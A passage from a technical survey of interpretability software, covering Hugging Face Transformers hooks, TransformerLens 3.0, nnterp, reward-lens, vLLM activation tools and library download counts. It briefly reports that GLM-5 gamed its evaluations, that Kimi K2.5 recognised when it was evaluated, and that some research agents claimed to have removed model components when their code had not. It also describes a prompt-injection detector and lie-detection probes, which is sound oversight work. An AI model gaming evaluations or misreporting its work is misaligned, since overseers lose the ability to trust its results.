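The debugger comes closest to TransformerLens's cache. It wraps a forward pass and logs each submodule's inputs and outputs to a file, with shapes and summary statistics, and can also save the full arrays. Hugging Face's *Model debugging toolboxes* describes it as a tool for people who add models to the library. They run the original model and the new version on the same input, then compare the two files to find the layer where the numbers start to differ. An interpretability researcher could use the saved arrays to train probes. However, the debugger switches off gradients, which rules out attribution patching, and it can't change values.

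Transformers uses output capture to implement `output_hidden_states=True`. Until February 2026, it captured outputs in recent models by temporarily replacing the `forward()` function of every relevant module. Running the same model in two threads at once could mix up their outputs and leak memory. *Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation* (Cyrilvallez, 2026) switched to PyTorch hooks, which Transformers installs the first time someone requests these outputs. On a short Llama input, this cut the time for a forward pass with captured outputs from 35.3 to 34.1 milliseconds.

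Transformers therefore now uses the same mechanism as baukit to read activations, but its developers did not make the change mainly for researchers. Cyrilvallez called the output options "somewhat niche" and justified the work by citing simple web servers, which run one model in several threads.

According to Hugging Face's *model output tracing*, whoever adds a model declares which class of module produces its hidden states and which produces its attention weights. The hooks collect only those outputs and don't change the computation.

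### Interventions in version 5

Transformers used to have two simple built-in interventions. Head masking switched off chosen attention heads during a forward pass, and head pruning removed them from the model. Version 5, released in January 2026, dropped both. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* explains that only a few old models supported them and that masking worked only with the slow "eager" version of attention.

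Two supported routes remain, and neither is mainly meant for interpretability. One is the custom attention function, which the developers added on 26 March 2025. Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* (2025) invites users to write their own function or "play around with existing ones", although the interface is mainly meant to let models switch between fast implementations. The missing mask described earlier is a hazard here. In Hugging Face's *Warn about forgetting attention mask functions*, a contributor reports changing a minor detail of the attention code and finding that the model had begun to "cheat" by looking at later tokens. The contributor responded by writing a warning for the documentation.

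The other route is to replace a whole class of modules. Hugging Face added this feature in early March 2026, according to the commit for its *Model patching API*. A researcher could write and register a version of `LlamaMLP` that adds a steering vector to its output, and every Llama model loaded after that would use the new class until the researcher removed it. Hugging Face's *Monkey patching (experimental feature)* recommends this only as a last resort. For most experiments, a hook is simpler and safer.

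The same guide describes a technique very close to activation patching. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. The guide shows how to record which experts the router selects in one run and force the model to use the same ones in another. An interpretability researcher could use this to test what the routing contributes to an answer. Hugging Face intended the technique for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model generates text and then trains on it. The training pass should use the same experts as the generating pass, even if the router's weights have changed slightly in between.

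Version 5 has no general function for reading or replacing an activation by name. A researcher who wants to patch the residual stream after layer 8 still has to find the module and attach a PyTorch hook.

### Why the models have no common hook points

Hugging Face's design principles make uniform hook points unlikely. Under "one model, one file", anyone should be able to read all of a model's core logic from top to bottom in a single file. The principle "standardize, don't abstract" keeps a model's behaviour in that file rather than in shared classes. The developers accept that this repeats a lot of code. For example, one three-line function for encoding token positions appears in more than 70 model files.

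This suits a researcher who wants to know exactly what Llama computes, because they only have to read one file to find, for example, its neuron values. But uniform hook points are easier to add when models share code. In the original HookedTransformer, all models shared one attention class, so Nanda could add a hook point for the queries once. In Transformers, somebody would have to add it to hundreds of files and keep the names consistent, or move attention into a shared class, which the principles forbid.

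The maintainers have rejected smaller abstractions than that. Most models that accept images mix image and text embeddings, and the team considered moving this step into a shared component. They decided against it so that a reader of Qwen2.5-VL's code would not have to open another file to understand the model.

The Transformers maintainers have since reduced the amount of repeated code they maintain by hand. A contributor now writes a short file that borrows parts from existing models, and a script expands it into a complete one. This cut the growth in hand-maintained code from about 362 lines a day to 25. In principle, the same script could insert hook points in every model. But the maintainers also promise not to break existing code, and renaming GPT-2's `transformer.h` to match Llama would break every script that uses the old name.

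### The change in version 4.54

That promise applies to public functions and outputs. Hooks also depend on internal code, which has little protection, as became clear with version 4.54 in July 2025.

Hugging Face's developers were simplifying their model files at the time and had reduced the one for Llama to 500 lines. The release notes, *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, explain that the developers moved the code for returning hidden states and attention weights out of the forward pass and into a separate utility. This is probably why Llama and Qwen layers stopped returning tuples. A layer had needed a tuple to return its attention weights with its activations, and once the utility collected the weights, only the activations were left. The notes list six breaking changes, including one to Whisper's word timestamps, but don't mention what layers return.

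Consider a hook that steers a batch of prompts:

```python
hidden = output[0]
hidden += steering_vector
```

As in the earlier tuple bug, `output[0]` used to be the whole batch and is now only the first prompt's part of it, so the second line steers only the first prompt.

With 32 prompts, the measured effect shrinks to a thirty-second of its true size. If the vector would raise a logit by 3.2 on every prompt, the average in the new version rises by only 0.1, and the researcher may conclude that steering hardly works. Testing on a single prompt wouldn't reveal the problem, because the first prompt is then the whole batch. Hooks that built and returned a new tuple would usually have crashed, which would have alerted the researcher.

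Dumas doesn't say how many experiments this bug affected. It didn't affect users of HookedTransformer, because their models didn't run Hugging Face's layers.

### nnterp

Dumas published nnterp in November 2025 to give nnsight users similar protection while keeping Hugging Face's models. It is a thin layer on top of nnsight that renames modules and tests the result.

nnterp gives the main modules of every supported model the same names. GPT-2's `transformer.h` and Llama's `model.layers` both become `layers`, and the original names continue to work. It also provides special attributes for reading and setting activations. `model.layers_output[5]` always refers to the array of activations after layer 5, whether the layer returns an array or a tuple, so the steering code above would work in either version of Transformers.

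Each time a user loads a model, nnterp checks that the outputs have the expected shapes, that interventions change the model's answer, and that skipping layers has sensible effects. If the user has asked for attention weights, it also checks that they sum to one. Users can run the same tests on their own models. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks and warns that they can miss subtle errors.

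The library supports more than 50 model variants. The paper groups them into 16 architecture families in its summary and 21 in its evaluation, perhaps because the list grew while Dumas was writing. Access to attention weights is the library's weakest point. nnterp finds them with nnsight's `.source` feature, which depends on the exact code inside Hugging Face's attention function, so renaming a variable there can break access. At publication, this access was unfinished for four model classes, including OpenAI's gpt-oss.

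nnterp also had no uniform names for queries, keys, values or neurons at that point, though Dumas planned to add them. It was enough for steering, patching layers and reading intermediate predictions. Someone searching for circuits at the level of ACDC would still have had to work with each model's own layout.

### How TransformerBridge works

TransformerLens had the finer hook points but was falling behind in the models it supported. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) calls adding models the biggest problem in versions 1 and 2. Contributors had to reproduce each new architecture's computation inside the single shared transformer, and requests for models came in faster than they could add them.

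The copies also contained mistakes. TransformerLens' *Releases* lists a fix in version 2.9 for "weird outputs" from the Bloom family when the library reused stored results for earlier tokens. That version also made several models behave more like the originals. Later notes list a correction to how Llama encodes token positions. Researchers who used an affected version were studying a slightly different model from the original.

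TransformerLens 3.0 came out on 17 April 2026 and reverses the design. Its new class, TransformerBridge, loads the Hugging Face model as it is and puts a common interface around it. An adapter for each architecture tells the bridge where to find the parts. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* gives the mappings for two familiar cases:

| Part | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | `transformer.wte` | `model.embed_tokens` |
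| Layers | `transformer.h` | `model.layers` |
| Queries, keys and values | `c_attn` | `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj` |
| Matrices into the MLP | `c_fc` | `gate_proj`, `up_proj` |
| Matrix out of the MLP | `c_proj` | `down_proj` |
| Final rescaling | `transformer.ln_f` | `model.norm` |

The adapter also records rules for reshaping the weights and facts about the design, such as how the model encodes positions. GPT-2 needs a special attention component to split the output of `c_attn`. For both models, the user gets separate weight matrices for each head, as in the old library.

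Most code looks the same as before:

```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()

logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache("The quick brown fox")
resid = cache["blocks.0.hook_in"]
```

The last line reads the residual stream entering the first layer. Its hook point used to be called `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, and that name still works as an alias. `run_with_hooks` needs no changes.

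New tests compare each adapter's outputs with those of the Hugging Face model. Larson was also building a tool that would use Anthropic's Claude to draft an adapter from a model's Hugging Face identifier, and hoped it would eventually automate the job.

### Reading the number of supported models

TransformerLens 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models. Version 2.0 had supported roughly two dozen families, so the range of designs about doubled if architectures and families are comparable units. Bryce Meyer, who designed the bridge, said version 2 supported about 200 models.

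Most of that rise probably comes from how the models are counted. One adapter covers every model with the same architecture, nearly 190 on average, and many of these will be finetuned versions of a few originals. The 9,000 figure is best understood as the number of models that should load, and the documentation separately lists those the developers have tested end to end.

The increase is still useful. For example, a student who wants to compare a Llama model with a version finetuned for medicine can probably load both without waiting for anyone to add the second. The bridge also has experimental support for Mamba, a non-transformer design that replaces attention with a running state. The TransformerLens introduction says the outputs match Hugging Face's bit for bit, though the main benchmark suite doesn't cover Mamba models because it assumes a transformer's structure.

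### What users lost in the change

Weight processing is now off by default, and users turn it on by calling `enable_compatibility_mode()`, as in the second line of the example. If someone moves an attribution script to the bridge and forgets that line, the script will leave out the learned scaling in LayerNorm and produce plausible but wrong numbers. The TransformerLens migration guide does prominently describe the new default as the biggest change in behaviour.

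Users could no longer have TransformerLens load only a model's first few layers, set a shorter maximum input length, move the model to a device, or split it across several GPUs. Losing the splitting option matters most, since a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes. Hugging Face's code can also split models, and the bridge accepts a model the user has already loaded, but at launch Larson had not yet tested and documented using the bridge with a split model.

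HookedTransformer remains available throughout version 3, but the next major version will remove it, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*. Circuit-tracer builds on HookedTransformer, so its developers would then have to adapt their code, stay on an old version of TransformerLens or rely on their nnsight alternative.

Hugging Face's internal changes can also now break TransformerLens. If Hugging Face renames a Llama module or changes what it returns, the adapter may need repair. These changes can also arrive faster, because Hugging Face moved from a minor release every five weeks to one every week with version 5. TransformerLens's tests should catch most such problems, but someone has to run them on each new version and fix what fails.

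### Small grants for the redesign

The maintainers raised money for this work on Manifund in 2025. They asked for $10,000 to pay Meyer for two months and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. The full goal of $30,000 would have supported Meyer's work on TransformerLens for the rest of the year.

Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply, and funded the two months. Nanda wrote that he had often heard complaints about the problem the bridge would solve, and that tools like this speed up the work of people outside big organisations. He also declared a conflict of interest, because he had created TransformerLens and some of his projects would benefit.

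The two months were meant to take the project to a beta release. Meyer later reported that the beta was out and covered 90% of the uses of version 2. The remaining 10% took a long time. Meyer then needed to step back, and Larson, a software engineer he had worked with before, took over as main maintainer in February 2026. Larson finished the release two months later.

The grants were small for software that so many circuit researchers depend on, and they probably got the bridge built sooner. Hugging Face had no reason to build it, and most researchers get little credit for maintaining someone else's library. But the general idea would have survived without the grants. Dumas had separately built nnterp, which put uniform names on top of Hugging Face's models, and could have added finer access later. Unlike nnterp, the bridge let people keep their existing TransformerLens code instead of rewriting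 it.

### reward-lens

Some researchers had already gone directly to Hugging Face. One reason was that TransformerLens assumed every model ends by predicting a token. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, wanted to study reward models, which developers use in training to score a language model's answers. A reward model has the body of an ordinary transformer but outputs a single number:

$$r = w^{\top} h_{\text{final}} + b$$

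Here $h_{\text{final}}$ is the residual stream at the last token, after the final rescaling, and $w$ is a learned vector. Direct logit attribution is easy to adapt to this score because multiplying a component's output by $w$ gives its direct contribution.

The mathematics was simple, but TransformerLens's higher-level functions required a matrix with one column for each entry in the vocabulary. Nadaf built reward-lens on Hugging Face's classes instead, which meant writing new code for the hooks but allowed the library to load almost any published reward model. Reward-lens has its own adapters, with ten functions each, which handle layers that return tuples, bare arrays or other containers, among other tasks. By April 2026, nnterp, TransformerBridge and reward-lens each had their own code for hiding the differences between Hugging Face's models.

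TransformerBridge might not have saved Nadaf this work, even if it had come out a year earlier. Its standard Llama adapter looks for an output module named `lm_head`, but in reward models that module is often named `score`. Nadaf would still have needed a new adapter and new attribution functions, though not new hooks.

The first results come from Nadaf's tests of two reward models based on eight-billion-parameter Llama models, using about 695 pairs of better and worse answers. For each attention block and MLP, Nadaf compared its direct contribution to the score with the effect of patching it. The correlation would be close to 1 if the two methods ranked the components alike, but it was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. Some disagreement is expected, because direct attribution ignores a component's effects on later layers, but correlations this low mean that direct attribution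 was no guide to which components mattered causally in these models.

### Which side adopted the other's work

Hugging Face adopted very little from the interpretability libraries. Transformers already returned hidden states and attention weights before those libraries existed, and it has no equivalent of TransformerLens's named hook points. Hugging Face also removed head masking after the libraries had become popular. The Adapters library, by contrast, added its own implementation of ReFT.

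TransformerLens now depends on Hugging Face's model code, as nnsight and pyvene did from the start. This division of labour is sensible because Hugging Face's developers add new architectures almost every week, and a project with one or two maintainers can't reproduce them all. The specialised libraries still have to provide common names, because Hugging Face's principles rule them out, and finer access and checks, because its developers have shown little interest in them.

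The arrangement leaves interpretability researchers dependent on a project that has more important users. On 26 October 2026, version 5.21.0 of Transformers broke part of the loading process in the inference engine vLLM. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows a fix three days later, with an apology to everyone affected. By contrast, interpretability researchers had to adapt their own code when layers stopped returning tuples.

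## Reading activations inside vLLM

vLLM runs models roughly ten times as fast as Hugging Face Transformers, but the techniques that make it fast also get in the way of hooks. Safety researchers therefore often generated a model's answers in vLLM, then loaded the same model in Transformers to study its activations. In 2026 several groups released tools that make the second step unnecessary.

### Why inference engines are hard to hook

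Batching is part of the difficulty. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) explains that an engine like vLLM chooses a new batch of tokens for every forward pass. The batch may include a whole prompt from one request and a single token from another. vLLM joins these tokens into one array, with a row for each token and no separate axis for requests.

An ordinary hook that adds a steering vector to this array steers every user's request. In Transformers, `output[:, -1]` selects the last token of each prompt, but in vLLM it would select the last number in every token's vector.

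Large models also need several GPUs. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs, while tensor parallelism gives each GPU a slice of every layer's matrices. With tensor parallelism, the GPUs add up their partial results after each attention block and MLP, so they all have the same copy of the residual stream. A researcher can read it from any GPU but has to steer on all of them to keep the copies the same.

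The last problem is compiled execution. Normally the CPU runs the model's Python code and starts each GPU operation separately. vLLM instead records the sequence of operations once, as a CUDA graph, and replays it on later passes without running the Python code. A PyTorch hook is a Python function, so the replay skips it. To use hooks, a researcher has to switch to "eager" execution, which runs the Python code on every pass.

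When Blum and colleagues steered a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average time between generated tokens was 154% longer with nnsight than in ordinary vLLM, and 443% longer with TransformerLens. Their system, OrigaMI, builds the intervention into the CUDA graph and increased that time by only 1.2%. The hook doesn't account for all of the TransformerLens slowdown, because TransformerLens doesn't run on vLLM and so also lacks its other optimisations.

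### How vLLM-Lens finds a request

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, released vLLM-Lens in April 2026. Cooney (2026), in *vLLM-lens*, describes a plugin that acts at three points:

1. The user attaches settings to a request, such as a list of layers to read or a steering vector to apply. The plugin installs PyTorch hooks if they aren't already there, and sends any steering vectors to the process that controls each GPU.
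2. During the forward pass, each hook uses vLLM's own records to find the rows that belong to each request. It reads or changes only those rows.
3. When a request finishes, the plugin collects its activations and returns them with the generated text.

Suppose a batch contains five tokens from request A, one from B and three from C. vLLM keeps a list of the requests and a list of boundaries, in this case 0, 5, 6 and 9. Request C therefore has rows 6 to 8. The core of the hook looks roughly like this:

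```python
for i, request in enumerate(req_ids):
    rows = slice(query_start_loc[i], query_start_loc[i + 1])
    if request in steering:
        output[rows] += steering[request]
    if request in capture:
        saved[request].append(output[rows].cpu())
```

The plugin steers on every GPU that holds the layer but saves activations from only one. It moves the saved activations to CPU memory and compresses them losslessly, so they don't fill up GPU memory. It also discards a few extra activations at the end, because vLLM often runs slightly ahead of the tokens it needs.

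A user can steer some requests in a batch, run probes on others and process the rest normally. The plugin also works with Inspect, a framework for testing AI models, so a lie-detection probe can run alongside an ordinary behavioural test.

vLLM-Lens covers only the residual stream. It has no access to single heads, neurons or attention patterns unless the user edits its source code, and Cooney recommends nnsight or TransformerLens to people who need more flexibility.

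### The benchmark and its limits

The developers timed 1,000 completions from OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter Meta model, on one GPU. Each tool saved the residual stream at one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as plain Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as nnsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM running without saving activations.

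By these figures, nnsight on vLLM took about 1.3 times as long as plain Transformers, so a fast engine isn't enough if the tool handles activations inefficiently. The developers attributed the slowdown to problems that nnsight's team was already fixing. In a provisional test of the updated code, nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four.

The result for TransformerLens is harder to interpret. In the earlier comparison by nnsight's developers, it patched activations in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as fast as the other libraries, but that test ran single forward passes on a fixed batch of 32 examples. In the vLLM-Lens test, each tool had to generate text. vLLM chose the batch size for the tools built on it, while for TransformerLens and plain Transformers the test started at 512 prompts and halved the batch until it fitted in memory. A tool that uses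 more memory per prompt gets a smaller batch, which may explain much of the gap.

The developers also warned that they had tuned vLLM-Lens on the same computing cluster they used for the benchmark, and that they hadn't tested nnsight's remote servers. But they expected vLLM-Lens to have a bigger advantage in realistic audits, where different requests in a batch need different operations.

Their main reason for building the plugin was to study very large models. Read and colleagues had recently found that GLM-5, a model with about 750 billion parameters, gamed its evaluations, and that Kimi K2.5, with a trillion, recognised when it was being evaluated. They didn't find the same behaviour in smaller models. To test the plugin at this scale, its developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples:

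| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1:58 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM-5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4:26 |

The three largest models ran across four or five machines. vLLM handled the difficult task of splitting them up, and the plugin added the code that tracks requests and activations. A skilled team could have written that code for its own use, as the institute did. A researcher with only Transformers would first have had to get a trillion-parameter model running across several machines. vLLM-Lens doesn't help researchers who lack a cluster, but nnsight's shared servers might.

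### vLLM's own extraction

vLLM can now also save activations without a plugin. Schmitt-Ulms (2026) contributed the code, which vLLM's maintainers merged on 2 March, and it became part of version 0.18.0.

The motive was speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a small draft model propose several tokens that the large model then checks in one pass. Some draft models work better when they receive the large model's hidden states, its residual-stream activations at chosen layers. Training a draft model requires a great many of these. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that developers previously had to use Transformers, which was slower and could give slightly different values, or patch vLLM and repair the patch as vLLM changed.

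The new feature reuses machinery that vLLM already had for draft models:

1. vLLM sets up a dummy draft model and passes it the hidden states from the chosen layers.
2. The dummy model computes nothing. It puts the hidden states in its own part of the KV cache, where vLLM normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. vLLM then manages their memory like the rest of the cache.
3. A separate component copies them from the cache to a file, and the user receives the file's location.

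vLLM uses a file because the arrays are too big to send back with an ordinary response. For Qwen3-8B, four layers of activations for 8,192 tokens take up 268 megabytes.

At launch, the feature saved activations only for prompt tokens, and writing the file blocked other work. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, by June 2026 users could also save activations for generated tokens, and vLLM wrote the files in the background. Users had to switch off chunked prefill, which processes long prompts in pieces.

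The feature still only copies activations, so it can't steer a model or patch activations from one run into another. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, November 2026) reported that vLLM by itself still ruled out most steering methods that modify internal states.

Researchers had wanted this access for some time. ProjectDMX's *Doing Internal-State Research on vLLM?* counts dozens of requests for hidden states and other activations in vLLM's issue tracker, although ProjectDMX has its own tool to promote. But vLLM's developers had a stronger reason to add extraction once their own software needed the activations. They would very likely have added it even if nobody had written an interpretability library.

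### IBM's vLLM-Hook and the figure of 12.23%

IBM Research's vLLM-Hook plugin gives wider access than vLLM-Lens. It can save hidden states, steer the residual stream, and save the queries and keys of attention heads. vLLM's fast attention code never stores the attention weights, so the plugin recalculates them afterwards from the saved queries and keys.

One of its applications looks for prompt injection, in which text from an outside source contains instructions meant to hijack the model. A configuration file lists 41 attention heads in IBM's Granite 3.1 8B that normally attend to the original instruction. If they attend to it less than usual, the input is suspicious. This check only needs the queries of the last token, so little data has to be saved.

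*vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) presents a survey of more than 600 papers from six AI conferences between 2023 and June 2026. In its chart, vLLM's own extraction scores 12.23% for "programmability" and vLLM-Hook scores 100%.

Ko and Chen don't explain how they arrived at these numbers, nor is there an explanation in the paper on version 1 or the introduction to IBM's *vLLM.hook* code. The most natural reading is that 12.23% of the papers, or about 73 of 600, used methods that need only hidden states. But the figure could also be a share of all the kinds of access the papers needed.

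The 100% figure is harder to believe. vLLM-Hook has three components, for hidden states, queries and keys, and steering. None of them provides gradients with respect to internal states, which Ko and Chen list among the things researchers need and vLLM lacks. Ko and Chen may have left out papers that vLLM-Hook couldn't support, or counted features that users could add themselves.

The survey by Blum and colleagues, which uses ten methods to represent 20 interpretability papers, allows a rough check on the lower figure. Two of the ten, a hallucination probe and a sparse autoencoder, only read activations after a layer's MLP, which vLLM's own extraction can probably supply. The other eight change activations or need attention scores. With such a small sample, 20% is compatible with IBM's figure. vLLM's own feature therefore plausibly covers only a small part of this research, but 12.23% is far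 too precise for a number with no published method.

IBM also has a commercial interest in making the gap look large, because it sells AI services and promotes vLLM-Hook to businesses. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* describes a bank that uploads examples of a model's mistakes and lets the tool find the connections that cause them. But according to Ko and colleagues, finding the important parts of the model is outside the project's current scope, and users have to do it themselves first.

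### Competing tools and upkeep

In May 2026, researchers at the University of Maryland published DMI-Lib, which replaces Python hooks with a GPU operation that becomes part of the CUDA graph (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*). The operation copies activations to a separate buffer, and another process moves them off the GPU. This added 0.4–6.8% to the running time of large offline batches in Transformers, and about 6% when serving requests in vLLM.

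They also found that an early version of vLLM-Hook took 10 to 15 times as long as plain vLLM to produce its first token. Version 1, from November, keeps the CUDA graphs by default, so this result no longer applies.

Between March and July 2026, four groups outside the vLLM project published ways of reading its activations. If the UK institute hadn't released vLLM-Lens, most of the tool's users would probably have had an alternative within months, though it might have been harder to use on several machines.

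Any of these tools will need regular repairs. vLLM (2025) warns developers against replacing parts of its code while it runs, because each upgrade can break the replacement, and recommends plugins instead. But a plugin that reads activations depends on vLLM's internal records. vLLM's *Model Runner V2* announced a complete rewrite of the component that prepares batches and runs the model, and version 1 of vLLM-Hook works only with the rewritten component.

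### Coding agents and the need for libraries

If a coding agent can write a hook in a minute, researchers have less need for a library that mainly saves typing. vLLM-Lens's developers kept it small partly because they had found that agents could add further hooks fairly easily. But they also found that agents struggled to reason about vLLM's internals, so they wrote an explanation of how the plugin works. Agents would probably have had trouble producing the first working example themselves.

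That was in April, and coding agents have improved since, but inference engines still seem difficult for them. *EngineAgent* (November 2026) builds a map of an engine's code, from high-level functions down to the operations for each kind of chip, so that agents can work out which parts belong together.

Some developers already see agents as a replacement for libraries. *Software Supply Chains are Dead* (2026) describes a team that needed to convert mathematical notation for Microsoft Office. After reviewing existing converters, the team considered having an agent write one instead. The paper proposes using agents this way more generally, to replace only the library functions a project uses.

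*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much libraries help agents in ordinary software. Agents attempted 242 programming problems, either with an established library or with none. Without a library, they passed 86.4% of the tests, about as many as in any other setup. The library mostly made their programs simpler. On a 100-point score that combines correctness with simplicity, agents scored about 47 with the library and 34 without it.

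This suggests that agents can often do without a library, but the researchers deliberately chose problems that were solvable without one, and every problem came with tests. Interpretability experiments seldom have a known right answer to test against. If an agent writes a hook that steers only the first prompt in a batch, as some people's hooks did after Transformers 4.54, the program still runs and produces a believable result. nnterp's automatic checks protect against this kind of mistake, and an agent working without them would have to think to write similar ones.

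Agents also tend to leave several versions of the same code. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents complete five tasks in a row in the same repository. The share of repositories containing a rewritten copy of existing code rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth, while the share of tests passed barely changed. In a research project, this could mean half a dozen slightly different hooks that someone has to find and fix when Transformers or vLLM changes what a layer returns.

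On the other hand, *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) notes that coding agents add libraries to projects without being told to, which could make popular libraries even more popular. The paper is a plan for an experiment and has no results yet.

So far, people who build agents for interpretability research have mostly given them existing libraries. The tools in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* run on TransformerLens. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), the agent starts with a HookedTransformer loaded. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) called the field "a dream problem for research agents", partly because so many toolkits exist.

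Tan also said that the main difficulty had shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work. Some agents claimed to have removed a component and measured the effect when their code had not done so. A library can't prevent false claims like these, but a reviewer can probably spot them sooner in a few familiar TransformerLens calls than in a page of newly written hooks.

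## How widely each library is used, and what the counts can show

A reviewer can recognise TransformerLens calls because many researchers already use the library, but it is hard to establish how many. Public counts differ hugely between the five libraries, often for reasons that have little to do with research.

### The counts side by side

DepScope's *transformer-lens* (2026) gives the library's weekly downloads from PyPI, the public index most people use to install Python packages. DepScope has similar pages for the other four libraries, and all five counts date from spring 2026. Captum's count has no exact date, but its page still listed version 0.8 as the latest, so the count is probably from before version 0.9 came out on 17 April.

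Figures for dependents (other people's code that needs the library) come from different sources and years. The sources include a comment on Manifund, a package page from the software distributor Cloudsmith, and Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword*, a list of packages with that tag.

| Library | Weekly downloads | Dependents | Papers on the project's own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | 108,350, spring 2026 (DepScope) | 65 projects, late 2025 (Cloudsmith) | – |
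| TransformerLens | 19,350, about 1 May 2026 (DepScope) | Over 500 public repositories, 2025 (Manifund) | 8, the dated ones from 2023 (TransformerLens) |
| SAELens | 18,241, early May 2026 (DepScope) | 2 packages, April 2025 (Ecosyste.ms) | – |
| nnsight | 6,807, 30 April 2026 (DepScope) | 2 packages and 1 repository, mid-2024 (Ecosyste.ms) | 32, 2026 (NDIF) |
| pyvene | 1,004, about 1 May 2026 (DepScope) | – | – |

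The figure of 500 repositories comes from Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, who was urging donors to fund the redesign of TransformerLens. Ali named Meta Research, Redwood Research, Decode Research and the AI evaluators METR and Apollo Research among the repositories' owners, but didn't explain the count. The number may come from GitHub, which lists the public repositories that declare a dependency on a package.

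A repository can hold a published study, a weekend project or answers to exercises, so the 500 repositories can't all be counted as research. The number also can't be compared with the others in its column. A package is software published for others to install, and most experiments never become one. In mid-2024, Ecosyste.ms listed only one repository that depended on nnsight, which is almost certainly too low because the library already had 155 stars on GitHub.

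The projects' own lists of papers mostly reflect how carefully someone maintains them. The TransformerLens gallery omits both the indirect-object circuit and the circuit-finding method by Hanna's team. NDIF asks for submissions and its list is four times as long, but that doesn't mean four times as many papers have used nnsight.

Citation counts would not be comparable either. Captum, nnsight and pyvene each have a paper that researchers can cite, while people who use TransformerLens usually cite its code repository, which citation databases often miss. NDIF asks users of nnsight and users of its servers to cite the same paper, so one can't tell from a citation whether anyone ran an experiment remotely.

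### What a download measures

PyPI doesn't display download counts. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls them "highly inaccurate" and "not particularly useful". The installer pip reuses files it has already downloaded, which lowers the count. Scripts and private copies of PyPI can raise it.

Automated builds probably account for a large part of the total. Many projects test their code on a fresh machine after every change, and each test may install every library again. If one project ran its tests 20 times a day on three versions of Python, and kept no downloaded files between runs, it would produce 420 downloads a week, more than 40% of pyvene's total. Counting only downloads made with pip doesn't exclude these builds, because they commonly use pip too. In the guide's example, 24.3 million of 26.2 million downloads of a popular testing tool came through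 pip.

Frequent releases also add downloads. According to PyPI Stats, mirrors (complete copies of PyPI) fetch each new version when it appears. By May 2026, SAELens had released 239 versions, about 107 of them in the previous year or so, while pyvene had released 17.

The download totals for TransformerLens and SAELens overlap, because installing SAELens normally installs TransformerLens too. If each of the 18,241 SAELens downloads also led to a TransformerLens download, only about 1,100 TransformerLens downloads would have come from other sources. The actual number is probably larger, since mirrors copy SAELens without installing its dependencies. Still, TransformerLens's narrow lead in the table is not evidence that more people choose it.

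Download counts can also understate research use. In April 2025, SAELens had 16,800 monthly downloads and its rival dictionary_learning had 194, according to Ecosyste.ms. Their GitHub stars were much closer, at 313 and 253, and the SAEBench team used dictionary_learning for its autoencoders. At that point dictionary_learning had been on PyPI for only two months, and most of its users had probably copied the code directly from GitHub, which PyPI doesn't count.

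Then there are plain errors. Another DepScope record for the same version of SAELens gives its weekly downloads as zero.

### Why Captum is so far ahead

Captum's total is more than five times that of TransformerLens, although circuit researchers seldom use it. Captum is advertised for vision, text and other kinds of model, so its potential users include anyone who wants to explain a PyTorch classifier. A French government index, code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*, lists two public-sector projects that depend on it, including a text-classification package from the national statistics institute.

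PyPI's log records when someone downloaded a file, which version it was and what installer they used, but not why they downloaded it. This means nobody can use the log to separate language-model researchers from Captum's other users.

It is also unclear how fast Captum is growing. Cloudsmith reported 59,740 weekly downloads in late 2025, a little over half of DepScope's figure a few months later. Use may have nearly doubled over the winter, but the two sites may count downloads differently, or a few large automated builds may have started.

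### Growth of the library or growth of the field

nnsight had 2,970 downloads a month in mid-2024. At its rate in spring 2026 it would have had about 29,000, roughly ten times as many. Its GitHub stars rose from 155 to 951 over about the same period, according to Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories*. SAELens rose even faster, from 2,577 downloads a month to a rate of about 78,000, though it was only two months old at the start.

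A library's use can grow tenfold without attracting anyone away from the alternatives if the number of people doing this research also grows tenfold. The totals therefore can't show whether nnsight became more popular relative to the alternatives, because they don't give its share of all interpretability work.

A small total can hide influence, too. People who use ReFT through the Adapters library, for example, never download pyvene.

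Even an exact count of users wouldn't measure how much a library added beyond what researchers would have had without it. The most popular library may be the easiest to replace if its popularity has encouraged others to build something similar.

### Which software papers use

No one seems to have published a count of the software that interpretability papers use. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a scoping review from July 2026, came close. Its reviewers recorded each source's model architecture, model size and technique, and whether an open-source implementation was available, but they didn't report totals for any of these. Totals for the implementations would only have shown how often code was available, not what software it was built on.

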